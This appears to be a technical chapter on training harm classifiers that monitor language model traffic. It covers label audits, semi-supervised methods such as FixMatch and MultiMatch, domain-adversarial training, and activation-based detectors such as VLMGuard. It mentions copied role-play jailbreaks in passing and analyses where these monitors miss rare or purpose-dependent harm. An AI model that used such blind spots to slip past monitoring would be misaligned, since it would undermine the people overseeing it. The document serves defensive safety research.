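OpenAI has published less about how it selects training data today. In 2025, it said that it built conventional classifiers from thousands of manually curated examples. For areas such as biology and self-harm, it used small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out relevant content, which a slower model called Safety Reasoner then judged against a written policy. Content that the fast classifier picks out but the slower model clears is useful to label. But like the 2022 pipeline, this system can't find content that the fast classifier misses, because that content never reaches the slower model. Sending a random sample straight to the slower model would help find it.

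More recent safeguards add other sources of conversations to label. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card describes classifiers that monitor the model's activations and automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. These automated systems could find conversations that look harmless individually, which any threshold on a single conversation's score would miss.

Stronger models haven't removed the need for human labels. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested six models on items that each had to be judged under several policies. Safety Reasoner did best, matching the reference labels on every policy for 52.2% of the items. The test is strict, since one wrong answer fails the whole item. Even so, a provider that sends people only the conversations on which models disagree would leave many shared mistakes uncorrected.

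### Checking the labels

Active learning selects many borderline items for labelling, and annotators agree less on these. OpenAI held regular sessions to review ambiguous cases and disagreements, and used them to clarify its instructions.

Markov and colleagues also audited their annotators. For each category, they checked 10 items that the annotators had marked as undesired, to find false alarms, and 10 that the classifier had scored above 50%, to get some idea of what the annotators had missed. They didn't sample at random because that would mostly have measured accuracy, which means little when harm is rare. They then computed the annotators' F1 score, treating the auditor's labels as the truth. This works much better than measuring plain agreement, but the audit still misses harm that both the annotator and the classifier missed.

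OpenAI also periodically checked for mistakes already in the training set. It split the set in half, trained a separate model on each half and had each model score the half it hadn't trained on, because a model can memorise a wrong label from its own training data and reproduce it. The team flagged any item where the model's prediction contradicted the existing label. Auditors checked a random sample of the flagged items, and if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged items.

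Suppose the two models contradict 2,000 labels and auditors check 200 of them. If 80 of the 200 are wrong, the error rate is 40%, and relabelling all 2,000 should correct about 800 mistakes. If the error rate were 25%, the team would not relabel the rest, even though about 500 of the 2,000 labels would be wrong. A provider might want a lower cut-off for a rare category, since a few dozen wrong labels could be a large share of that category's examples.

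Cross-scoring is good at finding careless errors, because they differ from the labels on similar items in the other half, but it is much worse at finding consistent ones. If every annotator misreads the policy on medical questions in the same way, both models learn the misreading and their scores agree with the wrong labels. The sessions on ambiguous cases are more likely to catch these mistakes because the people who wrote the policy take part.

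## Training on labelled and unlabelled text together

A provider might have a few thousand labelled conversations and millions of unlabelled ones. Semi-supervised learning trains the classifier on both at once. Nobody labels the extra text, so any benefit from it has to come from the text itself.

### When unlabelled text helps

Unlabelled text shows which kinds of text are common and which resemble one another, but not which are harmful. It provides evidence about p(x), the distribution of texts, while the classifier needs p(harmful | x), the chance that a particular text is harmful. Knowing p(x) helps only if similar texts usually deserve the same label. Researchers call this the cluster assumption, which holds that texts form clusters and that the boundary between harmful and harmless text runs through the sparse regions between clusters.

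Suppose users pass around a role-play prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules, and the log contains 500 variants of it, two of them labelled. A classifier trained on only those two might rely on the character's name and miss every variant that changes it. If the training data also includes the 498 unlabelled variants, the label can spread from one variant to the next, as long as each resembles its neighbours. Similarly, a few labels on harmless Dungeons & Dragons conversations could help the classifier recognise many similar conversations as harmless.

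The assumption fails when a small detail decides whether a text is harmful. For example, one user might ask which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed so that they can store them apart, while another asks so that they can fill a room with the gas. The two questions share nearly all their words, and a log probably contains hundreds more like them, with no gap between the innocent and the malicious ones. A semi-supervised method tends to give them all the same label, and more unlabelled text makes the classifier more confident in that mistake. Placing the boundary correctly requires labels on both kinds of question.

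Text in a deployment log probably clusters more by topic, language and format than by harm. Unlabelled text should therefore help most with harms that have a recognisable form, such as copied jailbreaks, and least with harms that depend on the user's purpose.

### FixMatch

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combines two older ideas in a method for classifying images. The first is consistency, which means that a classifier should give the same answer for two altered copies of the same item. The second is pseudo-labelling, which uses the classifier's own confident predictions as labels. Later researchers adapted the method to text.

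At each training step, the method takes a batch of labelled items and a larger batch of unlabelled ones, and minimises the loss

l = l_s + λ l_u

Here l_s is the ordinary loss on the labelled items. It is the average cross-entropy, which for one item is −ln of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The weight λ sets how much the unlabelled items count. Their loss is

l_u = (1/N) × Σ [max(q) ≥ τ] × H(q̂, Q)

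The sum runs over the N unlabelled items in the batch. For each item, FixMatch makes a weakly altered copy and a strongly altered copy. The classifier's probabilities for the weak copy are q, and the more probable class, q̂, becomes the pseudo-label. The square bracket equals 1 if the classifier's confidence reaches the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. Q is the classifier's prediction for the strong copy, and H is the cross-entropy between that prediction and the pseudo-label.

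Suppose an unlabelled prompt is a request for hourly messages telling an ex-girlfriend that the sender is watching her. The weak copy changes a word or two, and the classifier gives it a 0.97 probability of being harmful. This is above the threshold of 0.95, so the pseudo-label is "harmful". The strong copy is a request for hourly texts to a former partner that make it plain the sender can see where she is. The classifier gives this copy a probability of only 0.60, so the item's loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. Training raises the classifier's score for the strong copy, and at 0.80 the loss would be 0.22. If the weak copy had scored 0.90, below the threshold, the item would have added nothing to the loss.

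The classifier's prediction on the weak copy serves as the label because the classifier is more likely to be right about a text close to the original. The strong copy makes the task harder, so the classifier learns to recognise the same request in different words. But if the confident prediction is wrong, training on the strong copy teaches the classifier to repeat its mistake on the rewritten version.

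Sohn and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and λ to 1, and used 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images per step. Few unlabelled images pass the threshold early in training, but l_u always divides by all 448, so the unlabelled data has little influence at first and more as the classifier improves. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40 labels, four per class.

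The quality of the altered copies matters a lot when developers apply FixMatch to safety, because no alteration of text preserves the label as reliably as simple alterations of a photograph do. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a flip, a shift or a strong change of colour, but replacing one word can make a harmful request harmless or the reverse.

### MarginMatch and MultiMatch

FixMatch relies on the classifier's confidence at a single point in training. Sosea and Caragea (2023), in *MarginMatch*, found that some wrong pseudo-labels passed the threshold and stayed in use until the end of training. MarginMatch therefore also uses the classifier's earlier predictions for each item.

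MarginMatch computes a margin for each item and averages it over the course of training. The margin is the classifier's raw score for the pseudo-label, before conversion to a probability, minus the highest raw score for any other class. Suppose an item's margin in favour of "harmful" was −2, −1.5 and −1 in three earlier passes and is now 3. With two classes, a margin of 3 means a confidence of 0.953, so FixMatch would accept the label. MarginMatch would probably reject it, because the classifier classified the item as harmless in all three earlier passes, which brings the average margin down to about −0.4.

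Sosea and Caragea set the cut-off for the average margin using deliberately wrong labels. They assigned 5% of the unlabelled images to an invented class to which nothing belongs, to show what margins wrong labels produce during training. A pseudo-label's average margin has to be higher than 95% of those margins. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, MarginMatch had an error rate of 36.97% with four labels per class, compared with 48.21% for FixMatch. Most of that improvement came from confidence thresholds that vary by class, which MarginMatch took from an earlier method, FlexMatch. FlexMatch alone had an error rate of 39.99%.

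Sirbu, Popovici and colleagues (2025), in *MultiMatch*, added several classification heads. A head is the small final part of the network that turns its internal representation of a text into a prediction. MultiMatch has three heads on one shared network, and the pseudo-labels for each head come from the other two:

- If both of the other heads have a high average margin and agree, their label gets a weight of 1.
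- If only one of them has a high average margin, its label gets a larger weight, because the item is probably difficult but useful.
- If both have a low average margin, or both have a high one but disagree, MultiMatch drops the item for that step.

At least one of the two heads must also be confident at that moment. The extra heads make the network only about 1% larger. They provide only a limited check, because all three heads use the same representation and can all miss what it fails to capture.

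Across ten tests on film reviews, news and similar text, the average error was 33.21% with labels alone, 29.83% with FixMatch, 26.65% with MarginMatch and 26.37% with MultiMatch. These tests had equal numbers of examples in each class, which is far from true of a deployment log.

### Results for safety classifiers

In December 2025, Dinută and colleagues applied all three methods to prompts and responses labelled for harm. They knew of no earlier study that had applied semi-supervised learning to language model safety. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with about 180 million parameters, on 200 or 2,000 labelled examples, half of them harmful. They used the rest of the training set as unlabelled data, about 77,000 prompts for one task and 34,000 prompt-response pairs for the other.

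The table gives F1 on the harmful class for MultiMatch with altered copies written by a language model. This combination did best on prompts from WildGuard, the dataset used for training. Each number is an average of three runs.

| Test set | 200 labels alone | 200 labels + unlabelled | 2,000 labels alone | 2,000 labels + unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, WildGuard | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.828 | 0.856 |
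| Prompts, Aegis 2.0 | 0.642 | 0.672 | 0.769 | 0.776 |
| Prompts, OpenAI moderation set | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.659 | 0.585 |
| Responses, WildGuard | 0.586 | 0.607 | 0.689 | 0.704 |
| Responses, Aegis 2.0 | 0.566 | 0.538 | 0.632 | 0.683 |
| Responses, XSTest | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.641 | 0.672 |

When trained on every label in the training set, the classifier scored 0.870 on WildGuard prompts and 0.721 on WildGuard responses. For prompts, adding unlabelled data closed about 40% of the gap to the fully labelled score with 200 labels, and about two thirds with 2,000.

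Adding more labels helped more than adding unlabelled data. Going from 200 labels to 2,000 without any unlabelled data raised the prompt score by 0.080, while adding the unlabelled data to 200 labels raised it by 0.047. At the pace that Ferrao and colleagues measured, labelling 1,800 more examples would take about 29 hours. But half of those examples would have to be harmful, so collecting them would take far more work for a rare harm such as self-harm.

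The results for responses are less consistent. Dinută and colleagues report gains of 7–8 points with 200 labels on XSTest and Aegis 2.0, but these come from FixMatch with back-translated copies, which did best of the six combinations on each test. With 2,000 labels, the same combination lowered the XSTest score from 0.641 to 0.550. A provider has to choose a method before it knows which will do best, so the best result of six overstates the gain it could expect.

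When Dinută and colleagues added unlabelled data to 2,000 labelled examples, the score on OpenAI's moderation set fell from 0.659 to 0.585. All six combinations did worse on this test than labelled data alone. They suggest that their model was too small to generalise well and that their unlabelled data came from too few sources. The second explanation seems especially plausible, because the labelled and unlabelled data both came from WildGuard, while OpenAI's set consists of web text and model-written passages labelled under OpenAI's own definitions. More training on the unlabelled data probably made the classifier better at classifying text like WildGuard's and worse at classifying other text.

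### A benchmark with hidden labels

The unlabelled pool in this study was a labelled benchmark with the labels hidden, not deployment traffic. Of the 86,759 training items in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), about 87% are machine-written, about 11% come from earlier datasets that people wrote, and only 1,888, about 2%, are prompts from real conversations. GPT-4 produced many of the labels.

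The test is easier than real use in several ways. A little over half of the prompts are harmful, compared with 3.4% in OpenAI's traffic. The labelled items, the unlabelled pool and the WildGuard test set all come from largely the same process, so there is little distribution shift between them. Dinută and colleagues also removed texts that weren't in English, were made up of special characters or weren't requests, such as mathematical equations, although such texts are common in real logs. They kept a labelled validation set of 8,557 prompts, which a provider with only 200 labels wouldn't have.

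WildGuard is a hard test in one respect, though, because it includes, by design, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. These near-identical pairs should violate the cluster assumption, but MultiMatch still improved the score.

Some of the weakness on responses may come from the labels. When Rao and colleagues had people check 500 of GPT-4's labels, they agreed with 92% of the labels on prompts but only 82% on responses. Nobody appears to have repeated the study on a deployment log, so its gains are best read as showing what unlabelled text can do under favourable conditions.

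### Altering text without changing the harm

Dinută and colleagues compared two ways of making the strongly altered copies. One was back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, here through Russian, German, French and Romanian. Small differences in translation produce the new wording. Many of these copies were nearly identical to the original, but some, especially those that went through Russian, had a completely different meaning.

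The alternative was to instruct a language model to find the words in the text that might carry a harmful meaning, replace them with others that kept the same intent, and lightly paraphrase the rest. An ordinary chatbot would often refuse to do this with a harmful prompt, so the team used two small models without the usual safeguards, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a modified Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

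Rewriting worked much better than back-translation for prompts when labels were scarce. With 200 labels, FixMatch scored 0.670 on Aegis 2.0 with rewritten copies and 0.546 with back-translation, below the 0.642 from labels alone. On WildGuard, FixMatch with back-translation gave no gain. Rewriting targets the few words a classifier is most likely to rely on, whereas back-translation changes words regardless of their importance.

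For responses, back-translation did better with 200 labels and mostly worse with 2,000. Responses are longer, and the small models sometimes produced garbled rewrites. Stronger models would presumably produce better rewrites, but a model that can reliably find the harmful words in a text could probably also label the text, which might make FixMatch unnecessary.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains existing safety classifiers to give the same score to a response and its paraphrases, without any labels for harm. A language model first discards paraphrases that changed the meaning, a safeguard that FixMatch could also use. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a classifier that scored every response 0.5 would be perfectly consistent. The training has to start from a classifier that already works or include some labelled data, as FixMatch does.

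### Rare harm in the unlabelled pool

Harmful text is much rarer in a deployment log than in WildGuard, and the methods above are unreliable when one class is rare. Sirbu and colleagues tested them on film reviews with 1,000 labelled examples of one class and 10 of the other, plus ten times as many unlabelled reviews in the same ratio. The error rate was 49.95% for FixMatch, 49.60% for MarginMatch and 49.17% for MultiMatch. The test set had equal numbers of both classes, so giving every review the same label would have produced a 50% error rate. The results are barely better than that, which suggests the methods had learned little about the rare class.

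When the unlabelled pool had the reverse ratio, so that the class with 10 labels was the more common one there, MultiMatch's error fell to 26.05%, while the errors of FixMatch and MarginMatch stayed near 50%.

A safety team wouldn't normally train on such lopsided labels. In *Unraveling the Dynamics of Semi-Supervised Hate Speech Detection*, Ludwig, Alves Pinto and colleagues (2024) used 100 hateful and 100 harmless labelled comments and varied the share of hateful comments in a pool of 1,000 unlabelled ones. Using a simpler method than FixMatch, they trained a classifier on the 200 labelled comments, used it to assign pseudo-labels to the pool, and trained a new classifier on both sets. The first classifier had an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.76 for one trained on all 31,000 or so labels.

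The first classifier was biased towards "harmless", although its training labels were balanced. It produced more harmless pseudo-labels than hateful ones, and the harmless ones were more accurate. When the team kept every pseudo-label with a confidence above 0.80, the results held steady as the share of hate rose from 10% to 50%, and got worse above that. At some of the higher shares, the new classifier did worse than one trained on the 200 labels alone.

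Ludwig and colleagues also tried keeping the 10% of texts in each predicted class that the classifier was most confident about. This did best when the pool was balanced. They recommend the fixed threshold when the labelled and unlabelled text come from the same source. When the sources differ, they recommend the top 10%, because a classifier is confident about fewer texts from an unfamiliar source. They also suggest adding hateful text from public datasets to the unlabelled pool, since randomly collected text contains little of it.

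Even their lowest share of hate, 10%, is 250 times the prevalence of self-harm in OpenAI's prompts, 0.04%. At that prevalence, a pool of 100,000 log items would contain 40 that involve self-harm. Suppose a classifier confidently marks 30 of them as self-harm, but also 0.1% of the other items, or about 100. More than three quarters of its self-harm pseudo-labels are then wrong, and further training can reinforce these errors. A provider could first enrich the pool by keeping only items above some modest score, but this would miss self-harm items that score low, as does selecting high-scoring items for labelling.

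### Domain-adversarial training

Markov and colleagues used unlabelled production data to help classifiers trained on public datasets work on OpenAI's traffic. Their early labels came from those datasets, and the classifiers learned patterns that didn't hold in production. One early version gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets. Domain-adversarial training discourages this by making the classifier's internal representations of public and production text similar. The method needs a record of which set each item came from, but no labels for the production text.

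The network has three parts. A feature extractor, f_z, turns each text into a list of numbers. A classification head, f_c, uses those numbers to predict the categories of harm. A critic, f_d, turns the same numbers into a single score. The critic's objective is the gap between its average score on the public texts, D_s, and on the production texts, D_t:

L_d = | average of f_d(f_z(x)) over D_s − average of f_d(f_z(x)) over D_t |

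The whole network then solves a minimax problem, in which θ stands for the adjustable parameters of each part and L_c is the ordinary classification loss:

min over θ_z, θ_c of { L_c + λ × max over θ_d of L_d }

Training adjusts the critic to make the gap as large as possible, and the feature extractor to make it small while keeping label predictions accurate. Suppose the critic's average score is 0.8 on public text and 0.3 on production text, because hashtags are common in one and rare in the other. OpenAI set λ to 0.01, so this gap of 0.5 adds 0.005 to the loss. The feature extractor can reduce that penalty by giving less weight to hashtags. OpenAI also kept the critic's parameters within a narrow range. Without this limit, the critic could make the gap arbitrarily large by scaling up its scores.

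The gap approximates the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Older versions train an ordinary classifier to tell the two sets apart, but when that classifier separates them too easily, the feature extractor gets almost no signal for improving. Markov and colleagues found the Wasserstein version more stable.

The experiments tested domain-adversarial training (DAT) with 100,000 unlabelled production items at three stages of the project: with public labels only, after adding synthetic examples, and after adding labelled production items as well. The table gives the average AUPRC on production data over three runs, without and with DAT.

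| Category | Public | Public + DAT | Public and synthetic | Public and synthetic + DAT | All, with production labels | All + DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.640 | 0.633 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.356 | 0.453 | 0.482 |
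| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.777 | 0.911 | 0.936 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.507 | 0.443 | 0.533 |

With only public labels, the method improved the scores for every category. Once the training set included labelled production items, the score for hateful content fell from 0.843 to 0.818, and the scores for sexual content and violence also fell slightly. The score for self-harm rose by 0.011, but this is very weak evidence of improvement because the test set may have contained only a handful of self-harm cases.

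Markov and colleagues suspect that the scores for hate and violence fell because no single representation worked very well for both public and production text. The method also has a more basic problem when harm is more common in one set than in the other. If 30% of the public examples were harmful but only 3% of the production items were, a feature extractor that made the two sets indistinguishable would force the classifier to flag the same share of both. It would then flag too much production text or miss much of the harm in the public set. With λ at 0.01, the match is partial, which limits this problem. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a library for testing classifiers on data from several sources, also warns that adversarial training can make a classifier less robust when misleading correlations change between training and use.

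A newer method reweights the labelled examples as well as adjusting the representation. In *Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation*, Marchiori, Sinha and colleagues (2025) aimed to detect jailbreaks of robots, assuming that developers have only harmless examples from the robots. They trained a small model to tell general-purpose examples from robot data, then gave more weight to the general-purpose examples that looked most like robot data. They also rescaled the general-purpose examples so that their features varied together as they do in the robot data.

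Their detector caught an average of 98.85% of jailbreaks across three kinds of robot, while existing classifiers did little better than guessing. This supports the general idea but doesn't replicate OpenAI's result. The researchers added the jailbreak queries to the robot datasets themselves, and ordinary questions about driving or ships are much more uniform than a chatbot's traffic. A chatbot provider could easily try the weighting step by training a model to distinguish public examples from logged ones, then giving more weight to the public examples that resemble the logged ones.

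### Smaller gains as labels accumulate

Averaged over OpenAI's eight categories, domain-adversarial training added 0.147 to the AUPRC with public labels only, 0.075 with synthetic examples as well, and 0.015 with labelled production data. The gain probably shrank because labelled production items already show the classifier what OpenAI's traffic looks like and which parts of it are harmful. In Dinută and colleagues' results, MultiMatch's gain on WildGuard prompts also shrank, from 0.047 with 200 labels to 0.028 with 2,000. On XSTest and Aegis 2.0 responses, however, MultiMatch helped more with 2,000 labels.

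The number of labels in a category probably matters more than the total. At OpenAI's last stage, graphic violence, one of the weakest categories, still gained 0.090. A provider willing to run two classifiers could use the one trained with unlabelled data for weak categories and the ordinary one for the rest.

An early gain can also be useful even if it later disappears. Markov and colleagues point out that a classifier that does better on production traffic makes every round of active learning more effective. For a new category of harm with no production labels, domain-adversarial training could help the provider find its first few hundred real examples sooner.

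Unlabelled text may also help less when the base model is stronger. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested FixMatch and three related methods on large pretrained image models. Training on the labelled images alone often did as well, even with only a few labels per class, and sometimes the unlabelled images lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suspect that noisy pseudo-labels damage what the model learned in pretraining. They tuned every method equally and without a large labelled validation set, which many earlier comparisons had not done. Their results are for images, and text may differ. But DeBERTa-v3-base is small by current standards, so a provider that builds its classifier on a much larger language model should probably expect a smaller gain from unlabelled text than Dinută and colleagues found.

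## Separating harmful from harmless items by model activations

The semi-supervised methods start from human labels. A related approach uses the monitored model's activations to try to find the harmful items in a log, with few or no labels. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) used this approach to detect false statements in a model's answers. *VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) adapted it to detect malicious prompts that combine an image with text.

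### The contamination model

Both papers treat unlabelled traffic as a mixture of two distributions:

P_unlabelled = (1 − π) P_harmless + π P_harmful

Here π is the prevalence. Statisticians call this the Huber contamination model because a small share of items from another source contaminates data that is mostly clean. In HaloScope, "harmful" means false.

Any log fits this formula, so the formula alone can't separate the two groups. The methods also assume that harmful items have unusual activations. If most traffic is harmless, the average activation over the whole log is close to the harmless average, and harmful items should lie further from it.

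The procedure has six steps:

1. Run each item through the model and record the activations for the last token at one layer. This gives a vector f of several thousand numbers.
2. Centre the vectors by subtracting their average, μ.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the k directions, v_1 to v_k, along which the centred vectors vary most.
4. Score each item by its squared projections on those directions: score = (1/k) × Σ s_j ⟨f − μ, v_j⟩². The singular value s_j gives more weight to directions with more variation.
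5. Give items above a threshold T the pseudo-label "harmful" and the rest "harmless".
6. Train a small neural network to tell the two groups apart from their activations.

After that, classifying a new item requires only its activations and the small network, which takes 0.25 milliseconds per query in VLMGuard. A provider without access to the monitored model's activations can run the prompt through a small open-weight model and use that model's activations instead.

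### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers and the pool contains ten items, two of them harmful. The average vector is (3, 3).

| Items | Activations | After centring | Squared projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 harmless | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| 4 harmless | (1, 4) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
| 1 harmful | (11, 2) | (8, −1) | 64 |
| 1 harmful | (11, 4) | (8, 1) | 64 |

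After centring, the squares of the first number add up to 160 and those of the second to 10, so the top direction is horizontal and an item's squared projection is the square of its first number. The table omits the singular value because, with a single direction, it multiplies every score equally. Any threshold between 4 and 64 separates the groups perfectly.

Now suppose the second number reflects the length of the prompt and varies more, so that its centred values are −6 and 6. Their squares add up to 360 over the ten items, so the top direction becomes vertical and every item scores 36. The harmful items are as far from the harmless ones as before, but the score no longer separates the two groups. Using both directions would fix this example. But in a real model with thousands of dimensions, the difference between harmful and harmless items may not lie along the first few directions,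 and each extra direction adds more ordinary variation to the score.

### How large the gap has to be

Fang and colleagues worked out when the top direction is sure to point roughly from the harmless items towards the harmful ones. Let δ be the vector from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and Δ its length. The covariance of the whole pool then splits into two parts:

Σ = Σ_within + π(1 − π) δδᵀ

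Σ_within is the ordinary variation inside each group. The second part comes from the gap between the groups and adds a variance of π(1 − π)Δ² along δ. The top direction lies within 45 degrees of δ if

π(1 − π)Δ² ≥ 2‖Σ_within‖

where ‖Σ_within‖ is the ordinary variance in the direction where it is largest. In the table above, the left side is 0.2 × 0.8 × 10² = 16 and the right side is 2, so the condition holds. Once prompt length varies more, the right side is 72 and the condition fails.

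The required gap grows quickly as harm gets rarer. The table below gives the gap in standard deviations of the ordinary variation, again in the direction where that variation is largest.

| Prevalence | Gap required |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 |
| 10% | 4.7 |
| 0.5% | 20 |
| 0.04% | 71 |

The last row uses the prevalence of self-harm that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's prompts. A gap of 71 standard deviations is implausible for any real kind of harm.

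The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and VLMGuard can use several directions. Fang and colleagues found that, at a prevalence of 0.5%, the top three directions contained 56–65% of the squared gap and the top ten contained 80–89%, so the method can work when the condition for a single direction fails. But the top ten also include the main directions along which harmless prompts differ from one another.

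The theory also doesn't account for all of VLMGuard's results. According to the proof, the gap between the averages raises harmful items' scores relative to harmless ones in proportion to 1 − 2π. This advantage disappears when half the pool is malicious and reverses above that, since the harmless items are then the unusual ones. Yet VLMGuard did about as well when 90% of the pool was malicious as when 50% was, possibly because the malicious prompts in this benchmark vary more than the harmless ones, which would give them high scores at any prevalence. That may not be true of a provider's own log.

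### HaloScope's results

Both papers report AUROC multiplied by 100, so guessing gives 50. HaloScope scored 78.64 on LLaMA-2-7B's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A classifier trained on the same activations with correct labels scored 81.04. The best earlier method that Du and colleagues tested scored 67.95.

This result is now mainly of historical interest. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the 2.4-point difference between HaloScope and the supervised version could easily be chance, because the test set had only about 200 questions and HaloScope scored 76.39 on a different random split.

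The labels behind these scores are also rough. Du and colleagues counted an answer as true if its automatically measured similarity to a reference answer was high enough. When they measured similarity with ROUGE, which counts overlapping words, HaloScope scored 74.16. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues found that ROUGE often disagrees with human judgement, and that some established detectors do up to 45.9% worse on measures that agree more closely with human judgement.

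False answers are also far more common than harmful queries. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) ran a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on TruthfulQA and found that 370 of its 817 answers were false. HaloScope's success on such a pool is weak evidence that it can find one harmful item in a thousand.

### VLMGuard's results

VLMGuard is a more direct test for safety. Fang and colleagues combined harmless and malicious prompts from public benchmarks into three pools, then removed malicious prompts until only about 0.5% of the prompts were malicious. They used activations from two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, and compared the results with those from using GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, as a judge.

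| | JailBreakV and GPT4V | VLGuard and MLLMGuard | VLGuard and MSSBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMGuard with Qwen | 98.06 | 94.37 | 91.95 | 94.79 |
| VLMGuard with LLaVA | 96.58 | 91.94 | 90.47 | 93.00 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 94.18 | 86.41 | 87.62 | 89.40 |
| Malicious prompts in the pool | 80 of 16,103 | 4 of 981 | 6 of 1,281 | |

VLMGuard's tiny network on top of a 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.4, which is impressive, but the comparison favours VLMGuard. GPT-5.4 received no policy, only an instruction to give the probability that a request would lead to a harmful answer. The benchmarks use their own definitions of malicious, and some of the prompts they label malicious only ask for medical or financial advice. GPT-5.4 was not given these definitions, whereas VLMGuard's settings were tuned on labelled examples from the same benchmarks.

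The LLaVA result also depends on where in the network the activations come from. Fang and colleagues compared three places and used the best one for each model in their main results. With the place that worked best for Qwen, LLaVA would have averaged 88.5, slightly below GPT-5.4.

AUROC also doesn't show how well the detector would work at a usable threshold. On VLGuard and MLLMGuard, VLMGuard with Qwen caught 74.5% of malicious prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. If 0.5% of prompts were malicious, about 27% of its flags would be correct. If 0.04% were, only about 3% would be. Fang and colleagues also report a recall of 33.27% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the test set had only 558 harmless prompts, and 0.1% of that is less than one prompt. The figure is therefore the recall at a threshold where VLMGuard flagged none of the harmless prompts. The true false positive rate at that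 threshold could still be as high as about 0.5%.

### How many labels the methods use

Du and colleagues, for HaloScope, and Fang and colleagues, for VLMGuard, used 100 labelled validation items per benchmark to choose the layer, the number of directions k and the threshold T, although both groups say their method needs no human annotation. A model of this size has around 30 layers, so trying 15 values of k for each gives about 450 candidate scores. Choosing the score that best separates the labelled items is a mild form of supervised training.

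The validation set of 100 prompts probably contained more malicious prompts than some of the pools did. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a random sample of that size has a 61% chance of containing no malicious prompts, and AUROC can't be calculated without both malicious and harmless examples. If half of the set was malicious, Fang and colleagues had 50 labelled malicious prompts to help find the 4 or 6 unlabelled ones in the two smaller pools. Even at a prevalence of 0.5%, a provider would have to label about 10,000 random prompts to find 50 malicious ones.

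An obvious comparison is therefore a probe trained directly on the 100 labelled items, but neither paper reports one. Fang and colleagues compared VLMGuard with GuardRank, a detector trained on fully labelled data. With LLaVA, VLMGuard scored lower on two of the three benchmarks (96.58 against 98.03 and 91.94 against 92.17) and higher on the third (90.47 against 88.14). GuardRank is a different kind of detector, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the labels.

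Another useful control would be a pool with no malicious prompts. On VLGuard and MSSBench, VLMGuard still scored 88.16 at a prevalence of 0.1%, when the pool contained one malicious prompt among more than a thousand. One example can't provide much information about malicious prompts in general, so most of that score probably came from the labelled validation set and from differences between the benchmark's prompts that would show up even with no malicious prompt in the pool.

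Adding harmless data made VLMGuard worse. Fang and colleagues kept the same malicious prompts in the pool and varied the number of harmless ones. The AUROC fell from 97.81 with 100 harmless prompts to 96.18 with 400 and 91.95 with 1,275. This is a serious problem for a method meant to use large logs. The largest pool had about 210 harmless prompts for each malicious one, while a log in which 0.04% of prompts are malicious has about 2,500. Fang and colleagues suggest filtering out harmless prompts from time to time, but a provider would need another classifier to recognise them.

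Members of the HaloScope team have since made the use of labels explicit. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) starts from a small labelled set and adds pseudo-labelled generations. It learns a vector that, when added to the model's activations, pushes true and false answers further apart. The pseudo-labelling method also accounts for the unequal sizes of the two groups.

### Why the second classifier helps

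The score in step 4 can serve as a detector by itself, but in both papers the network in step 6 beat it on every benchmark in the comparison, even though many of the network's training labels were wrong. In the pool from VLGuard and MSSBench, VLMGuard gave 20 of the 1,281 prompts the pseudo-label "malicious". Only 5 of those 20 were actually malicious, and the whole pool contained 6 malicious prompts.

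One reason is that the network receives the full activation vector, whereas the score uses only k directions. The score also squares each projection, so two prompts that differ from the average in opposite ways can get the same score. The network can learn that only one side is harmful.

Another reason is that wrong labels do less damage when they are unrelated to one another. If the 15 harmless prompts are unusual for 15 different reasons, the network has no common pattern to learn from them, whereas the 5 malicious prompts may share one. VLMGuard also averages the training loss separately over the two groups, so each of the 20 prompts counts about 63 times as much as one of the other 1,261. This keeps the larger group from outweighing the few malicious examples.

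In an ideal case, the wrong labels wouldn't affect the ranking at all. Let r be how many times more common a given activation pattern is among malicious prompts than among harmless ones. If the mislabelled prompts were random members of their groups, the pattern would be more common in the flagged group than in the unflagged group by a factor of

(0.25r + 0.75) / (0.0008r + 0.9992)

because 25% of the flagged group and 0.08% of the unflagged group are malicious. This factor is 1 when r is 1, about 3.2 when r is 10 and about 24 when r is 100. It always rises with r, so a perfect classifier for the noisy groups would rank prompts exactly as a perfect classifier for the true groups would.

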